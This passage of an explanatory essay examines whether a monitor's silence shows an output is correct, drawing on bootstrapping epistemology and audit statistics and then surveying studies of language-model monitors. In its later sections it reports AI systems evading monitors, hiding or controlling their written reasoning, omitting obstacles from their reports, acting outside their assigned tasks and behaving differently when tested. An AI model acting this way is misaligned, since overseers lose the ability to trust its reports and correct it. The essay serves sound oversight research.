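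She may be able to recover the lost support. Once the checker is working again, the company can run it on that week's summaries. Out of 200, it should flag about 27, including 8 of the 10 or so that are wrong, and the lack of a flag on the rest will be as good evidence as usual that they are right. If the checker had been working all week and only the display had failed, its log would already contain the flags. A summary flagged in the log would have about a 30 per cent chance of being wrong, while the others would keep the support she thought they had. But if the checker could never test cancellation clauses, running it again won't help, and she has to reconsider every summary for which she relied on it to test them, however long ago she read it.

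## Can a monitor's own record show that its silence is reliable?

Planting errors and comparing summaries with contracts both take time. Suppose the manager tries to save that time by keeping a record as she works. Whenever she reads a summary with no warning beside it, she concludes that the summary is right, and so counts the checker's silence as a success. After the 865 unflagged summaries in the lawyers' sample, she has 865 successes and no failures, so she decides that the checker's silence is reliable.

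Ten of those summaries were wrong, and her method counts all ten as successes. It would also have given a crashed checker 1,000 successes out of 1,000.

### Bootstrapping

Philosophers call this kind of reasoning bootstrapping. Jonathan Vogel used it in 2000 to argue that reliabilism is false, and the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Circularity* describes his example. Roxanne trusts her car's gas gauge, which is reliable, although she has no evidence that it is. When it reads "F", she believes the tank is full. She then notes that on this occasion the gauge reads "F" and the tank is full. After doing this many times with different readings, she infers that the gauge is reliable. Reading the gauge, believing an accurate gauge and generalising from many cases are all reliable processes. A reliabilist therefore seems forced to say that Roxanne now knows her gauge is reliable,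 although she has never looked in the tank.

In 2002 Stewart Cohen argued that the same problem arises for any theory on which a source can give someone knowledge before she knows the source is reliable. Pollock's theory is one, because it lets an object's red look justify believing that the object is red, unless there is a defeater. Bergmann's proper functionalism seems to be another, since he denies that a justified belief always needs a second belief about its credentials. Coherentists, who think that beliefs justify one another as a system, can say that Roxanne knows nothing about her tank until she also knows the gauge is reliable. James Van Cleve answers that she could still acquire both pieces of knowledge by the same steps.

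Cohen (2010), in *Bootstrapping, Defeasible Reasoning, and A Priori Justification*, explains why the procedure seems absurd. He imagines testing his colour vision by looking at coloured cards and judging their colours, with nobody to tell him whether he is right. Before he sees the first card, he knows he will conclude that his vision worked. The test might reveal some faults, for instance if a card seemed to keep changing colour. But if red things always looked green to him, he would notice nothing. Similarly, the manager might become suspicious if two unflagged summaries of one contract contradicted each other, but not if both contained the same mistake.

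Titelbaum, in *Tell Me You Love Me*, calls such a procedure a "no-lose investigation". The investigator starts without justification for a claim, but knows in advance that she will gain justification for it if it is true and will find nothing against it if it is false. In his example, a king wants to know whether a jester called Giacomo is a ladies' man. The king orders him to tell true stories of his conquests if he has any, and otherwise to invent convincing ones. Even if the stories are true, the king cannot learn the answer from them. Titelbaum holds that, apart from odd cases such as memory loss, no correct theory of justification allows a no-lose investigation.

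### Which step is wrong?

Vogel later proposed that nobody can justify a belief in a method's reliability by using that method. Cohen objects that the rule, as Vogel words it, also forbids using the method to justify any belief that supports that conclusion, so it rules out even a justified belief that the first card is red. Brueckner (2013), in *Bootstrapping, evidentialist internalism, and rule circularity*, argues that reliabilists could block bootstrapping in the same way, which would leave Vogel's theory with no advantage over theirs.

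Jonathan Weisberg proposes that a chain of reasoning supports its conclusion only if its starting premises support that conclusion on their own. The checker's silence about a summary is not in itself evidence that the checker is reliable, so the manager can't make it evidence by first inferring that the summary is right. Cohen replies that this rule would let someone believe that a card looks red and is red, but not that its apparent colour matches its real one, although the second claim follows from the first. Douven and Kelp, in *Proper bootstrapping*, consider Weisberg's rule too broad and argue that weaker restrictions are enough.

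Cohen's own solution is that bootstrapping involves no mistake but gives no new reason to trust the source. If an object's looking red is a good reason to believe that it is red, someone can work out before seeing any card that if it looks red, it is red. Looking at the cards tells them only what colours the cards are. This may be right about eyesight, if trusting our eyes is a basic part of being rational. It is much less plausible for a contract checker, because nobody can work out by reasoning alone that a particular program catches most errors.

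His diagnosis is still useful once a monitor has passed a real test. Weisberg describes a woman, Starla, who knows that the Times is reliable. Each time she reads and believes a sentence in it, she becomes slightly more confident that the next one is true. Cohen agrees that she has no right to this extra confidence, and explains that she already expected the sentence to be true and has learned only what it says. Likewise, a manager who knows the lawyers' figures already expects 98.8 per cent of unflagged summaries to be right. Reading another thousand of these summaries without checking them against the contracts gives her no reason to raise that figure.

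Fred Dretske and Robert Nozick argued that someone knows a claim only if she would not believe it if it were false. The manager fails this test, because she would have called the checker reliable however many errors it missed. Their account gives the right result here, but few philosophers accept it as a general theory of knowledge. It implies that people can fail to know things that obviously follow from what they know.

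Bergmann focuses on people who already doubt the source. If a colleague has told the manager that the checker is unreliable, his warning undercuts every belief in her record, so the manager can't use that record to answer him. But as the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out, Roxanne has no doubts about her gauge. She only lacks information about it, and bootstrapping still seems the wrong way to get it, when the obvious way is to check the gauge against a dipstick in the tank.

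### Reviewing only the flags

A company can do real checks and still learn nothing about its monitor's misses. Suppose its lawyers compare every flagged summary with the contract and never look at the others. They read 135 summaries and find 40 real errors and 95 false alarms. Their review reveals that about 30 per cent of flags are correct, but it gives no information about the 10 errors that the checker missed. They would have got the same result in each of these situations:

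| Errors among the 865 unflagged summaries | Share of all errors that the checker caught | Chance that an unflagged summary is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 0% |
| 10 | 80% | 1.2% |
| 360 | 10% | 42% |

Medical statisticians call the resulting error "verification bias". It arises when doctors are more likely to check for the disease, for example by taking a tissue sample, in patients who tested positive. Ill patients who tested negative then seldom appear in the figures, so the test seems to miss fewer cases than it does.

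Reviewing a sample of the unflagged summaries removes the bias only if the company corrects for the fraction it reviewed. If the lawyers read all the flagged summaries and a random tenth of the others, they will find, on average, 1 of the 10 errors the checker missed. If the company just adds up the errors they found, the checker will seem to have caught 40 out of 41, or 98 per cent. But each unflagged summary they read stands for ten, so the one miss should count as about ten. That gives 40 out of 50, or the correct figure of 80 per cent.

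The bias can also make the checker worse. If its developer retrains it only on the reviewed flags, it can learn from its false alarms but not from its misses. It will probably raise fewer flags, and anyone who looks only at the share of correct flags will think it has improved.

### Random audits and the rule of three

The remedy is to draw a random sample of unflagged outputs and have someone judge them by a standard that doesn't depend on the monitor. At the company, lawyers would read the sampled contracts. Unlike the manager's record, their review can reveal errors the monitor missed.

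The sample has to be random because other ways of choosing tend to favour certain kinds of summary. Summaries that drew complaints contain more errors than usual, and summaries of short contracts, which are quicker to check, probably contain fewer.

Suppose the lawyers read 300 randomly chosen unflagged summaries and find no errors. This doesn't show that there are none. If a proportion p of all unflagged summaries is wrong, the chance of finding no errors in a sample of n is

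(1 − p)ⁿ.

For n = 300, this chance falls to 5 per cent when p is about 1 per cent. So if more than 1 per cent of unflagged summaries were wrong, the lawyers would have had less than a 5 per cent chance of finding no errors. Statisticians call 1 per cent the 95 per cent upper bound. The rule of three gives a quick estimate of this bound, which is about 3/n after n cases without an error.

The checker's actual error rate is 1.2 per cent, so a sample of 300 would contain three or four errors on average and would have about a 3 per cent chance of containing none. If the lawyers found three, their best estimate of the error rate would be 1 per cent, with an upper bound of about 2.6 per cent.

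An audit of this size is too small to judge the supplier with the unusual layout, which accounts for only 80 of the 865 unflagged summaries. A sample of 300 would include about 28 of them. Even if all 28 were right, the upper bound on that supplier's error rate would be about 10 per cent, which is the actual rate. If the company relies on the checker for these contracts, it should take a separate, larger sample of their summaries.

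A sample may be clean because the summariser makes few errors rather than because the checker catches them. To tell, the company has to estimate what share of errors the checker catches, either by combining the audit with the reviewed flags or by planting errors.

### When the error is one in 100,000

Suppose the company is worried about a disastrous error that occurs in only one unflagged summary in 100,000. A random sample of 300 has about a 0.3 per cent chance of containing one, so a clean sample is almost no evidence that such errors are absent. To bring the upper bound down to one in 100,000, the lawyers would have to read 300,000 summaries without finding an error, which would take one lawyer more than 40 years at 15 minutes per summary.

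The lawyers can save work by looking where errors are more likely. Suppose half of these errors are among the 1 per cent of unflagged summaries that came closest to the threshold for a warning. One in 2,000 of those summaries would then be wrong, and the lawyers would have about a 95 per cent chance of finding an error by reading 6,000 of them. But they would learn nothing about the other half of the errors, which the checker didn't rate as suspicious and which may be more worrying. They can plant errors to test whether the checker catches known kinds of disaster, but this wouldn't show how often real ones occur.

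### Humphreys and Durán on egregious errors

Even a precise error rate may not be enough for trust. In a 2020 lecture, the philosopher of science Paul Humphreys argued that an algorithm that is nearly always right can still fail to provide knowledge if its rare errors are bad enough. He calls these errors "statistically insignificant but serious". Durán (2025) replies to him in *In defense of reliabilist epistemology of algorithms*, and illustrates the idea with a facial recognition program that has an excellent record of identifying suspects and then wrongly identifies one person. The error hardly changes the program's success rate, but on Humphreys's view it can be reason enough to stop calling the program reliable.

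Another of Durán's examples is the first flight of the Ariane 5 rocket, which was destroyed about 37 seconds after launch. Its guidance system, reused from Ariane 4, failed when it converted a number for the rocket's horizontal velocity into a format too small to hold it. The system had worked well on Ariane 4, so someone who considered only its record would have called it reliable.

Durán thinks that Humphreys has found a real problem, but one for every theory of trust in algorithms, not just reliabilism. In his own theory, computational reliabilism, the success rate is only one sign of reliability. Others include sound scientific concepts in the program's design and scrutiny by the people who use and study it. A serious error then prompts users to ask which of these signs misled them, and he suggests a response for each case:

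- **A random fault.** Users run the program again under similar conditions. If the error doesn't recur, it may have been bad luck, and they can go on regarding the program as reliable.
- **Changed conditions.** A facial recognition program built for uncovered faces makes mistakes when people wear masks. Users should suspend their trust until the old conditions return or someone adapts the program.
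- **A bad reason for trust.** One program supposedly recognised criminals from their faces with about 95 per cent accuracy, but it used no theory or concept of crime. Users should stop relying on accuracy alone if a better indicator is available.
- **A missing check.** NarxCare, a system that looks for misuse of prescription drugs, wrongly flagged a patient because it counted her pets' prescriptions as hers. Doctors should examine such cases, and their judgement can override the program's output.

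The advice about random faults is the least convincing. Durán concedes that nobody could sensibly rerun the Ariane launch, and instead treats that case as a bad reason for trust. A contract checker is easy to rerun, but if its output is partly random, it may catch an error on the second run that it missed on the first. The company would still have acted on the first result, so the error rate should include such misses whatever their cause.

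Durán's responses also begin after somebody has noticed the error. This works for the rocket and the wrongly flagged patient, but a silent checker's misses can go unnoticed for years. Durán observes that forensic experts can tolerate a program's occasional mistakes when other evidence, such as DNA, decides the case, but that problems arise when the program alone decides it. A manager who acts on unflagged summaries without opening the contracts is using the checker as the last safeguard, so she depends on someone auditing it.

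An error can be egregious because it is very expensive or because it is so obvious that no competent checker would make it, and Humphreys's claim is easier to assess if we separate the two. The expense matters to what the company should do. An error that occurs once in 100,000 summaries and loses the company 10 million euros has an average cost of 100 euros per summary, whereas one that occurs once in 100 and loses it 100 euros has an average cost of only 1 euro. But a missing "not" is no harder to detect in an expensive contract than in a cheap one, so the cost of missing it doesn't show how good the checker is.

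An obvious error is different, because a checker that misses one may have stopped working or may never have been able to catch it. The company should then doubt the checker's other silences, even if its measured error rate has barely changed. So Humphreys is right that the frequency of errors isn't all that matters. But if a single serious error were always enough to withdraw trust, we could trust hardly any algorithm or human expert. Durán similarly objects that Humphreys expects more than any theory of knowledge can provide.

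### Who checks the judges?

An audit's accuracy depends on how well people judge the sample. If the lawyers notice 70 per cent of the errors in the summaries they read, finding none in 300 gives an upper bound of about 1.4 per cent rather than 1 per cent. The 50 errors in their original sample would also be only the ones they noticed.

False alarms matter more when real errors are rare. If the lawyers wrongly reject one correct summary in 1,000, then in an audit of 300,000 summaries they will report about 300 errors that don't exist and at most about 3 that do. A second lawyer can reread the rejected summaries and remove most of the false alarms, but she won't find the errors that her colleague overlooked.

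The most serious problem is that the judges may miss the same errors as the monitor. If the cancellation fee is in a separate price list that neither the checker nor the lawyers open, the lawyers will find nothing wrong. The risk is greatest if the lawyers also labelled the checker's training data. The lawyers may also read unflagged summaries less carefully, so it helps to mix flagged and unflagged ones in the sample and hide which is which.

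So the company needs some reason to trust the lawyers, and then some reason to trust whatever supports that. Ancient sceptics posed a general version of this regress, the problem of the criterion. To know that a belief is true, we must first know that its source is reliable, but to know that, we must first know that some of the source's beliefs are true. *Frictional coherentism* (Wright 2011), a comment on Ernest Sosa, discusses the resulting dilemma. If we must know that perception is reliable before we trust it, it is hard to see how we could ever find out. If we can trust it without knowing this, bootstrapping seems to be allowed.

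Wright's answer, in a 2004 paper, is that some trust needs no evidence. Nobody can investigate anything without taking some things for granted, and Wright thinks we are entitled to do so. He follows Wittgenstein, who compared these assumptions to the hinges on which a door turns. The *Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy* reports the objection that this shows only that it is practical to trust our sources, not that they are likely to be right. Even if that objection fails, Wright's argument doesn't extend to the checker. The company may have to take for granted that its lawyers can see the page and remember the start of a sentence, but it can easily investigate a contract checker without assuming that it works.

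It is usually better to stop at independent evidence. The lawyers' reading of the contracts is an independent check on the checker, as a dipstick is on Roxanne's gauge. Titelbaum complains that philosophers say very little about what makes a check independent. For monitors, a reasonable minimum is that the check could have produced a bad result if the monitor were bad. The lawyers' audit meets this standard for errors they can recognise. It doesn't refute a sceptic who doubts everybody's eyesight, but that sceptic has no more reason to doubt the checker than to doubt the contract.

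A company with two different monitors can also use the reviewed flags alone to estimate how many errors both missed. Ecologists use a similar method to count fish. They catch some, mark them and release them, then see how many of a second catch have marks. Suppose the company runs two checkers on the 1,000 summaries and its lawyers review every flag. Each checker catches 40 real errors, including 32 that both catch. The second checker has therefore caught 80 per cent of the first one's errors. If it is equally good at catching the errors the first one missed, its 40 are 80 per cent of all errors, which makes 50 in total. The two checkers have caught 48 between them, so about 2 remain.

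But this works only if the checkers' misses are independent:

| Second checker | Real errors that both caught | Estimated total | Estimated number that both missed | Actual number that both missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Misses errors independently of the first | 32 | 50 | 2 | 2 |
| Misses five of the first checker's ten misses | 35 | 46 | 1 | 5 |
| Copy of the first | 40 | 40 | 0 | 10 |

Agreement between monitors can't by itself establish that their silence is reliable, because the more blind spots they share, the better their record looks. Two identical monitors would agree perfectly and seem to have missed nothing. To check for errors that both missed, someone still has to read a random sample of the summaries that neither flagged.

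## How often do current AI monitors stay silent when something is wrong?

The contract checker in the earlier examples has invented rates. It catches 80 per cent of errors and raises false alarms on 10 per cent of correct summaries. Researchers have measured how real language models perform as monitors, and in one detailed test from 2026, no model's silence was as good evidence that an output is correct as the checker's.

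### Finding false steps in physics solutions

That test comes from *The Answer Is Not the Argument* (Yeadon, Juárez and colleagues, 2026), which asked eight models to find false statements in written solutions to physics problems. The task resembles the contract checker's, except that the monitor has no contract to compare the text with. The 79 problems came from Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of questions that the best models still often get wrong. Three models solved each problem in numbered steps, producing 237 solutions whose mistakes were the models' own rather than planted.

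Physicists annotated 174 of the 237 solutions. Two models debated all 237, and one of them had also written a third of the solutions. The lead author then settled the disagreements without seeing which side had proposed which label. Under the final labels, 130 solutions were sound, 83 reached a wrong answer, and 24 reached the right answer but contained a false step, so 107 (45 per cent) were faulty.

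The table gives each monitor's results when it saw only the problem and the solution. The last two columns apply the likelihood calculation to these results, first at the study's base rate and then at the 5 per cent base rate assumed for the contract summaries.

| Monitor | Faulty solutions flagged | Sound solutions flagged | Chance that an unflagged solution is faulty, if 45% are | The same, if 5% are |
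|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 97% | 92% | 23% | 1.9% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 77% | 18% | 19% | 1.5% |
| Fable 5 | 73% | 4% | 19% | 1.5% |
| Qwen3-32B | 68% | 62% | 41% | 4.3% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 65% | 46% | 35% | 3.3% |
| Grok 4.3 | 43% | 16% | 36% | 3.5% |
| Kimi K3 | 39% | 10% | 36% | 3.5% |
| Qwen-2.5-72B | 34% | 26% | 42% | 4.5% |

If the risk of error is 5 per cent, silence from Gemini 3.1 Pro or Fable 5 would reduce it to 1.5 per cent, close to the contract checker's 1.2 per cent. Fable 5 raised far fewer false alarms than Gemini but missed slightly more errors, and these differences offset each other, so a reader who sees only the silence can trust either model about equally. Silence from Qwen-2.5-72B would leave the risk close to 5 per cent.

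DeepSeek V4 Flash caught the largest share of faulty solutions, but only because it flagged nearly everything. It was silent on 13 of the 237 solutions, and 3 of those were faulty. Thirteen cases are too few to say much about how reliable its silence is. It also flagged nine in ten sound solutions, so a company could hardly use it as a monitor.

Some catches were also partly luck. On average, the monitors flagged 62 per cent of the faulty solutions but named the correct step in only 26 per cent. A flag on the wrong step still gives the reader a reason to look again, so it counts as a catch here. But it is weaker evidence that the monitor understood the physics and would therefore catch a similar error elsewhere.

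The labels are also uncertain, because the physicists and the debating models agreed on whether a solution contained an error in 79 per cent of the cases that both examined. If some of the solutions labelled error-free contain errors that everybody missed, the monitors' silence was weaker evidence of a correct solution than the table suggests.

### When the monitor already knows the answer

Developers usually test monitors on questions with known answers, and some give the monitor the answer. To measure the effect, Yeadon and colleagues gave the same monitors the right answer, said it was known to be correct, and warned that a solution can reach it by bad reasoning. The average share of faulty solutions flagged rose from 62 to 84 per cent, and false alarms fell from about 35 to 24 per cent. At these average rates, if 5 per cent of solutions were faulty, an unflagged solution would have a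 1.1 per cent chance of being faulty when the monitor was given the answer, compared with 3.0 per cent when it wasn't.

Nearly all of the improvement came from the 83 solutions with wrong answers, where the share flagged rose from about 65 to about 95 per cent. A monitor could flag these just by comparing the final answer with the one it had been given. A simple program that made only this comparison would have flagged 78 per cent of all the faulty solutions, with no false alarms.

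The study calls the other 24 faulty solutions critical because they reach the right answer despite a false step. On average, monitors flagged 52 per cent of these when they didn't know the answer and 44 per cent when they did. With so few cases, this doesn't establish a decline, since the 95 per cent interval runs from a fall of 20 percentage points to a rise of 3. But there is no sign of the improvement seen elsewhere. Of all the solutions with right answers, 16 per cent contained a false step. Among those that an average monitor didn't flag, the figure was about 12 per cent, whether or not the monitor knew the answer.

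Most of the critical errors did not affect the conclusion. In eight cases the model made the error while exploring an idea or later repaired it, in seven the false claim was a side remark, and in seven a slip in the calculation did not change the answer. Only two solutions reached the right answer without a valid argument for it. One of them was for a question about whether a resonance frequency of a violin goes up or down when a mute adds mass to the bridge. The model correctly answered "down", but its reason was that the amplitude decreases, which is a different quantity.

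A manager who only wants to know whether cancellation is free may not care about such errors. They matter more to someone deciding whether to trust the summariser with the next contract, where the same bad reasoning may give a wrong answer.

In a further experiment, researchers gave seven of the monitors 82 solutions with wrong answers and told them that each solution's answer was known to be correct. The share flagged was 66 percentage points lower than when the monitors were given the true answer, and 39 points lower than when they were given no answer. Among the stronger monitors, Gemini 3.1 Pro flagged 84 per cent of these solutions without an answer and 27 per cent with the false one, while Fable 5 went from 83 to 19 per cent. Even if Fable 5 raised no false alarms when given the false answer, its silence would reduce a 5 per cent risk of error only to 4.1 per cent.

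The false answer made monitors overlook errors that they could find without it. In 177 cases, a monitor given no answer had pinpointed the first false step. Monitors passed the solution in only 2 of these cases when given the true answer, but in 98 when given the false one. Wrong answers also led monitors to flag sound work. When monitors received a wrong answer alongside 50 sound solutions, their flag rate rose by 58 percentage points, and 83 per cent of the new flags were for a step in the middle of the solution, where nothing was wrong.

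This can happen without anyone intending to mislead a monitor. Of the 99 exam questions that the researchers examined closely, 16 had an official answer that was wrong or physically defective. Suppose a company gives its contract checker last year's summary, marked as approved by the legal department, as a guide for assessing this year's. If last year's summary wrongly says that cancellation is free and the summariser has repeated the mistake, the checker is less likely to flag it than if it had only the contract to compare against. A manager who learns of this setup has an undercutting defeater for the checker's silence about anything the two summaries share.

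Going by the study, if a developer reports that a monitor caught 84 per cent of errors in a test where it had the correct answers, a user whose monitor doesn't have them should expect it to catch closer to 62 per cent.

### Do models make the same mistakes?

Many companies use one language model to judge the answers of another. In the simplest arrangement, the judge answers the question itself and approves any answer that matches its own, so it misses an error whenever it makes the same one.

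Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, measured how often two models that are both wrong give the same wrong answer. They used the answers of 349 models to 12,032 multiple-choice questions from one public leaderboard, and of 71 models to 14,042 questions from another. The wrong answers matched 42 per cent of the time on the first leaderboard, compared with 13 per cent expected by chance, and 60 per cent of the time on the second, compared with 33 per cent. Matches were more common between models that came from the same company, shared a basic design or were of similar size. They were also more common between more accurate models, even when those models came from different companies.

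Some of this agreement probably comes from tempting wrong options that people might choose too. The cause makes no difference to someone relying on a judge. Suppose a model answers 1,000 questions with four options each and gets 50 wrong. The judge also gets 25 of those 50 questions wrong, and it rejects 5 per cent of the model's right answers. If the judge's wrong choices were random, it would pass about 8 of the wrong answers, and an answer it passed would have a 0.9 per cent chance of being wrong. At the 60 per cent agreement that Kim and colleagues found, it would pass 15, and the chance would be 1.6 per cent.

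The study also used some of the models to judge the others. Each judge overestimated the accuracy of models less accurate than itself, especially those from the same company, because it accepted wrong answers that matched its own. It underestimated more accurate models because it rejected right answers to questions it had got wrong. These errors can offset each other, so a judge can estimate a model's accuracy well and still be a poor monitor. For example, a judge that accepts 30 of 50 wrong answers and rejects 30 of 950 right ones will correctly estimate the model's accuracy at 95 per cent but miss 60 per cent of the errors.

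Adding more models does not necessarily help. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) tested fifteen models on questions about Colombian law. When models got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong option 87 per cent of the time on average. A majority vote of all fifteen was right on 84.3 per cent of questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5 per cent. On 98.4 per cent of questions, at least one model was right.

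This suggests using a panel of models to detect disagreement instead of to vote. If a company flagged every question on which any of the fifteen models disagreed, wrong answers would go unflagged on at most 1.6 per cent of all questions. But the company would also flag every question that only the weakest model got wrong, and with fifteen models there could be a great many of those.

Models also share errors when they predict events. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared forecasts by three models from different companies on 568 questions. The correlation between their errors averaged 0.77 (0 means unrelated, 1 means identical). The study gives 0.1 to 0.3 as typical for human forecasters. Surprising events make every sensible forecast wrong, so these results may overstate how much models share other kinds of errors. The models tested were also fairly old by 2026.

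More recently, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, had OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra review records of an earlier model from the same family, GPT-6 Astra, in a simulation. Exame's *IA escreve justificativas falsas para as próprias respostas* (2026) reports that the monitor missed 19 per cent of the records that contained a violation when it saw only the actions, and 51 per cent when it also saw the model's full written reasoning. Even if the monitor never raised a false alarm, its silence would reduce a 5 per cent risk of a violation to 1.0 per cent in the first case and only to 2.6 per cent in the second.

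AISI warns that models from the same family may have similar blind spots. That could explain the result, but so could a written justification persuasive enough to fool any reader. According to Exame, OpenAI gives neither the number of records nor an explanation, so the figures should be treated with caution. Yeadon and colleagues found no clear family effect in their data. When the monitors did not have the right answer, Gemini 3.1 Pro's catch rate was 8 percentage points lower for its own faulty solutions than for other models', while Fable 5's was 7 points higher for those by its relative Claude Opus 4.7. When the monitors had the answer, both differences reversed. None of the differences was statistically significant, but the samples were too small to rule out a modest effect.

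The value of a second monitor's silence depends on what share of the first monitor's misses it would also miss. These studies don't measure that share directly, but they make it a poor assumption that the two monitors' misses are independent. A company that buys a second monitor built on another leading model should expect its silence to add less than an independent monitor's would, and can't assume that choosing the most accurate model will help.

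### Faults that no single step contains

Monitors may also miss problems with AI agents, which use tools to carry out tasks over many steps. Suppose the manager asks an agent to find out when one contract expires. The agent opens the contract, opens the supplier's other contracts to compare their terms, drafts a letter proposing new dates and sends it. Each step follows reasonably from the one before, but the manager didn't ask it to negotiate. A monitor that checks only whether each step is a sensible use of the tools may find nothing wrong.

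*Beyond Suspicious Steps* (He, Wang and Zhang, 2026) tested nine measures of how suspicious a single step looks, each with three models. The test used records of agents that used ordinary system tools for purposes the user had not authorised, such as copying data out or deleting logs. Results were scored by AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen bad case gets a more suspicious score than a randomly chosen good one, so guessing scores 50 per cent. The best of the 27 combinations reached 73 per cent. One common measure, based on how uncertain the model is about its next words, scored between 47 and 56 per cent.

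The researchers then had models score each whole record on three questions: whether the agent had stayed within its role, whether it was still pursuing the user's goal, and whether it had evidence for what it did. These scores reached 97 to 99 per cent. The researchers also built a monitor that asks the same questions while the agent is still working. With the two larger models tested, it scored above 93 per cent on F1, a measure that combines the share of faults caught with the share of flags that are correct. A monitor with that score must catch at least 87 per cent of the faults. At a base rate of 5 per cent, if the monitor stayed silent, there would be less than a 1 per cent chance that the agent had departed from its task.

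That would be better than the contract checker, but the test probably overstates how well the monitor performs. He and colleagues constructed the faulty records so that each violated the role, the goal or the evidence, the three things their monitor checks. The monitor also did worse when an agent only appeared to make progress, such as by seeming to verify something without closing the gap in its evidence. Whether it could detect this depended on whether the task's completion was visible from outside.

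Checking every step also produces more false alarms. If a monitor wrongly flags 2 per cent of sound steps and its mistakes are independent, it will raise at least one false alarm in 22 per cent of sound 12-step tasks and 87 per cent of sound 100-step tasks. To reduce the rate for 100-step tasks to 10 per cent, the company would have to raise the threshold until the monitor flagged only about one sound step in 1,000, and the monitor would then miss more faulty steps.

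Yeadon and colleagues also had their physics monitors check solutions one step at a time, with the later steps hidden. The monitors missed 42 per cent of the faulty solutions, compared with 38 per cent when they read the whole solution, and correctly identified the faulty step less often. The two conditions differed in several ways, so the gap can't be attributed to the hidden steps alone. But a monitor that has to stop an agent before it acts must judge without seeing the later steps, so tests on completed records may overstate its performance.

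If a monitor is just as likely to pass each step whether or not the task as a whole has gone wrong, even a hundred unflagged steps provide no evidence that the agent is doing what the manager asked.

### What can a monitor learn from written reasoning?

Many models write out their reasoning, usually called a chain of thought, before they answer, which gives a monitor more to read than the answer alone. Korbak, Balesni and colleagues (2025), in *Chain of Thought Monitorability*, recommended developing this kind of monitoring but warned that it is imperfect and lets some misbehaviour through. Monitorability is how well someone can tell from the available evidence what a model is doing.

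A model's reasoning can contain information that its answer leaves out. *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026) gave models questions with misleading hints. When the reasoning acknowledged the hint's influence, a monitor that read only the answer would have missed it 55 per cent of the time. In 12 per cent of cases, neither the reasoning nor the answer acknowledged the hint, so even a monitor that read both would have stayed silent.

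Developers now report that written reasoning is becoming less informative. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), published with GPT-6 Astra on 3 September, states that the model has lower monitorability than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra is better at controlling what it writes in its reasoning and less likely to include anything incriminating. When testers instructed it to evade monitors, it sometimes succeeded. OpenAI found no sign that the model hides messages inside innocent-looking text, and says its evidence of evasion comes largely from these instructed tests. But The Stack's *OpenAI admits "monitorability" has tumbled for its new Astra model* quotes a broader finding from the system card, the technical report released with the model: "significantly lower full-context monitorability across most output token lengths".

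In March 2026, OpenAI's *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that's good* presented models' lack of control over their reasoning as reassuring. Researchers asked thirteen models to follow instructions about how to write their reasoning, such as avoiding certain words. Business Standard's *Future AI models may lie to appear safe in tests* gives success rates between 0.1 and 15.4 per cent. Six months later, according to Financial Express' *AI can explain how it 'thinks'*, Astra succeeded in 60.9 per cent of cases with reasoning of moderate length, against 16.1 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol. A model's ability to control its reasoning removes one reason to think it couldn't hide something there, though it doesn't show that the model conceals anything in ordinary use.

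A decline in monitorability also makes a drop in flags harder to interpret. In a simulation of more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, Astra received about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour as GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI presents this as evidence that Astra behaves better, but flags would also halve if the model's behaviour stayed the same and the monitor went from catching 80 per cent of violations to catching 40 per cent. In separate OpenAI evaluations, Astra respected security boundaries better than its predecessor, which supports OpenAI's interpretation. However, Financial Express reports an AISI simulation in which Astra attacked targets outside its assigned task in 29.2 per cent of runs, compared with 6.3 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol. Without measuring how many violations the monitor missed, we can't tell from the number of flags whether Astra behaves better.

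OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (November 2026) studied two indirect signs of monitorability: how much a model can do without writing any reasoning, and how well it can control what it writes. Better initial training and some design changes improved what models could do without written reasoning, and later training by reward could increase their control over what they write. OpenAI calls both signs imperfect but concludes that models will become harder to monitor through their reasoning as they become more capable. According to the GPT-6.2 Astra system card, quoted in thezvi's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, the new model is more likely than GPT-6 Astra to omit known obstacles when it reports on its work. A monitor that checks only whether the statements in a report are true would pass such a report.

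Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues found in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (2026), a December report from AISI, that many of the properties that make models monitorable are weakening, some faster than they had expected. One such property is models' need to write out their reasoning. 凤凰网科技's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on the findings, says that GPT-6 Astra, without writing out any working, solved mathematics problems that would take a strong student about 40 minutes. The limit for earlier models was about 6 minutes. When a model can do that much reasoning without writing it down, a monitor may find nothing wrong only because the relevant part was never written.

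### From test rates to everyday use

None of these rates can directly replace the contract checker's invented ones. The physics monitors faced questions chosen for their difficulty. They might do better on an ordinary contract, where the correct terms are on the page, or worse, because a mistaken summary of a cancellation clause can still read well. The rates also describe only eight models, and Yeadon and colleagues note that the companies hosting such models can change them without notice.

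The likelihood calculation can adjust for a different base rate, but only if the errors are as hard to detect as before, and often they won't be. Suppose 50 of 1,000 summaries are wrong, 30 with easy errors and 20 with hard ones. The checker catches 95 per cent of the easy errors and 30 per cent of the hard ones, and it wrongly flags a tenth of the correct summaries. An unflagged summary then has a 1.8 per cent chance of being wrong. If a better summariser eliminates all the easy errors, the error rate falls from 5 to 2 per cent, but the chance that an unflagged summary is wrong falls only to 1.6 per cent, because the checker, though unchanged, now catches 30 per cent of errors instead of 69. The finding that more accurate models share more of their errors suggests that this may be common when the summariser and checker both use leading models.

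Models may also behave differently when someone is testing them. Exame describes a November study in which OpenAI counted how often six models wrote that they suspected they were being evaluated. Depending on the model, they did so in 57 to 84 per cent of attempts at one test, but in 5 to 24 per cent of episodes examined from real use of Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. The reasoning that monitors read in tests is therefore not representative of what they will read in real use, and a monitor's rates in tests may not hold there.

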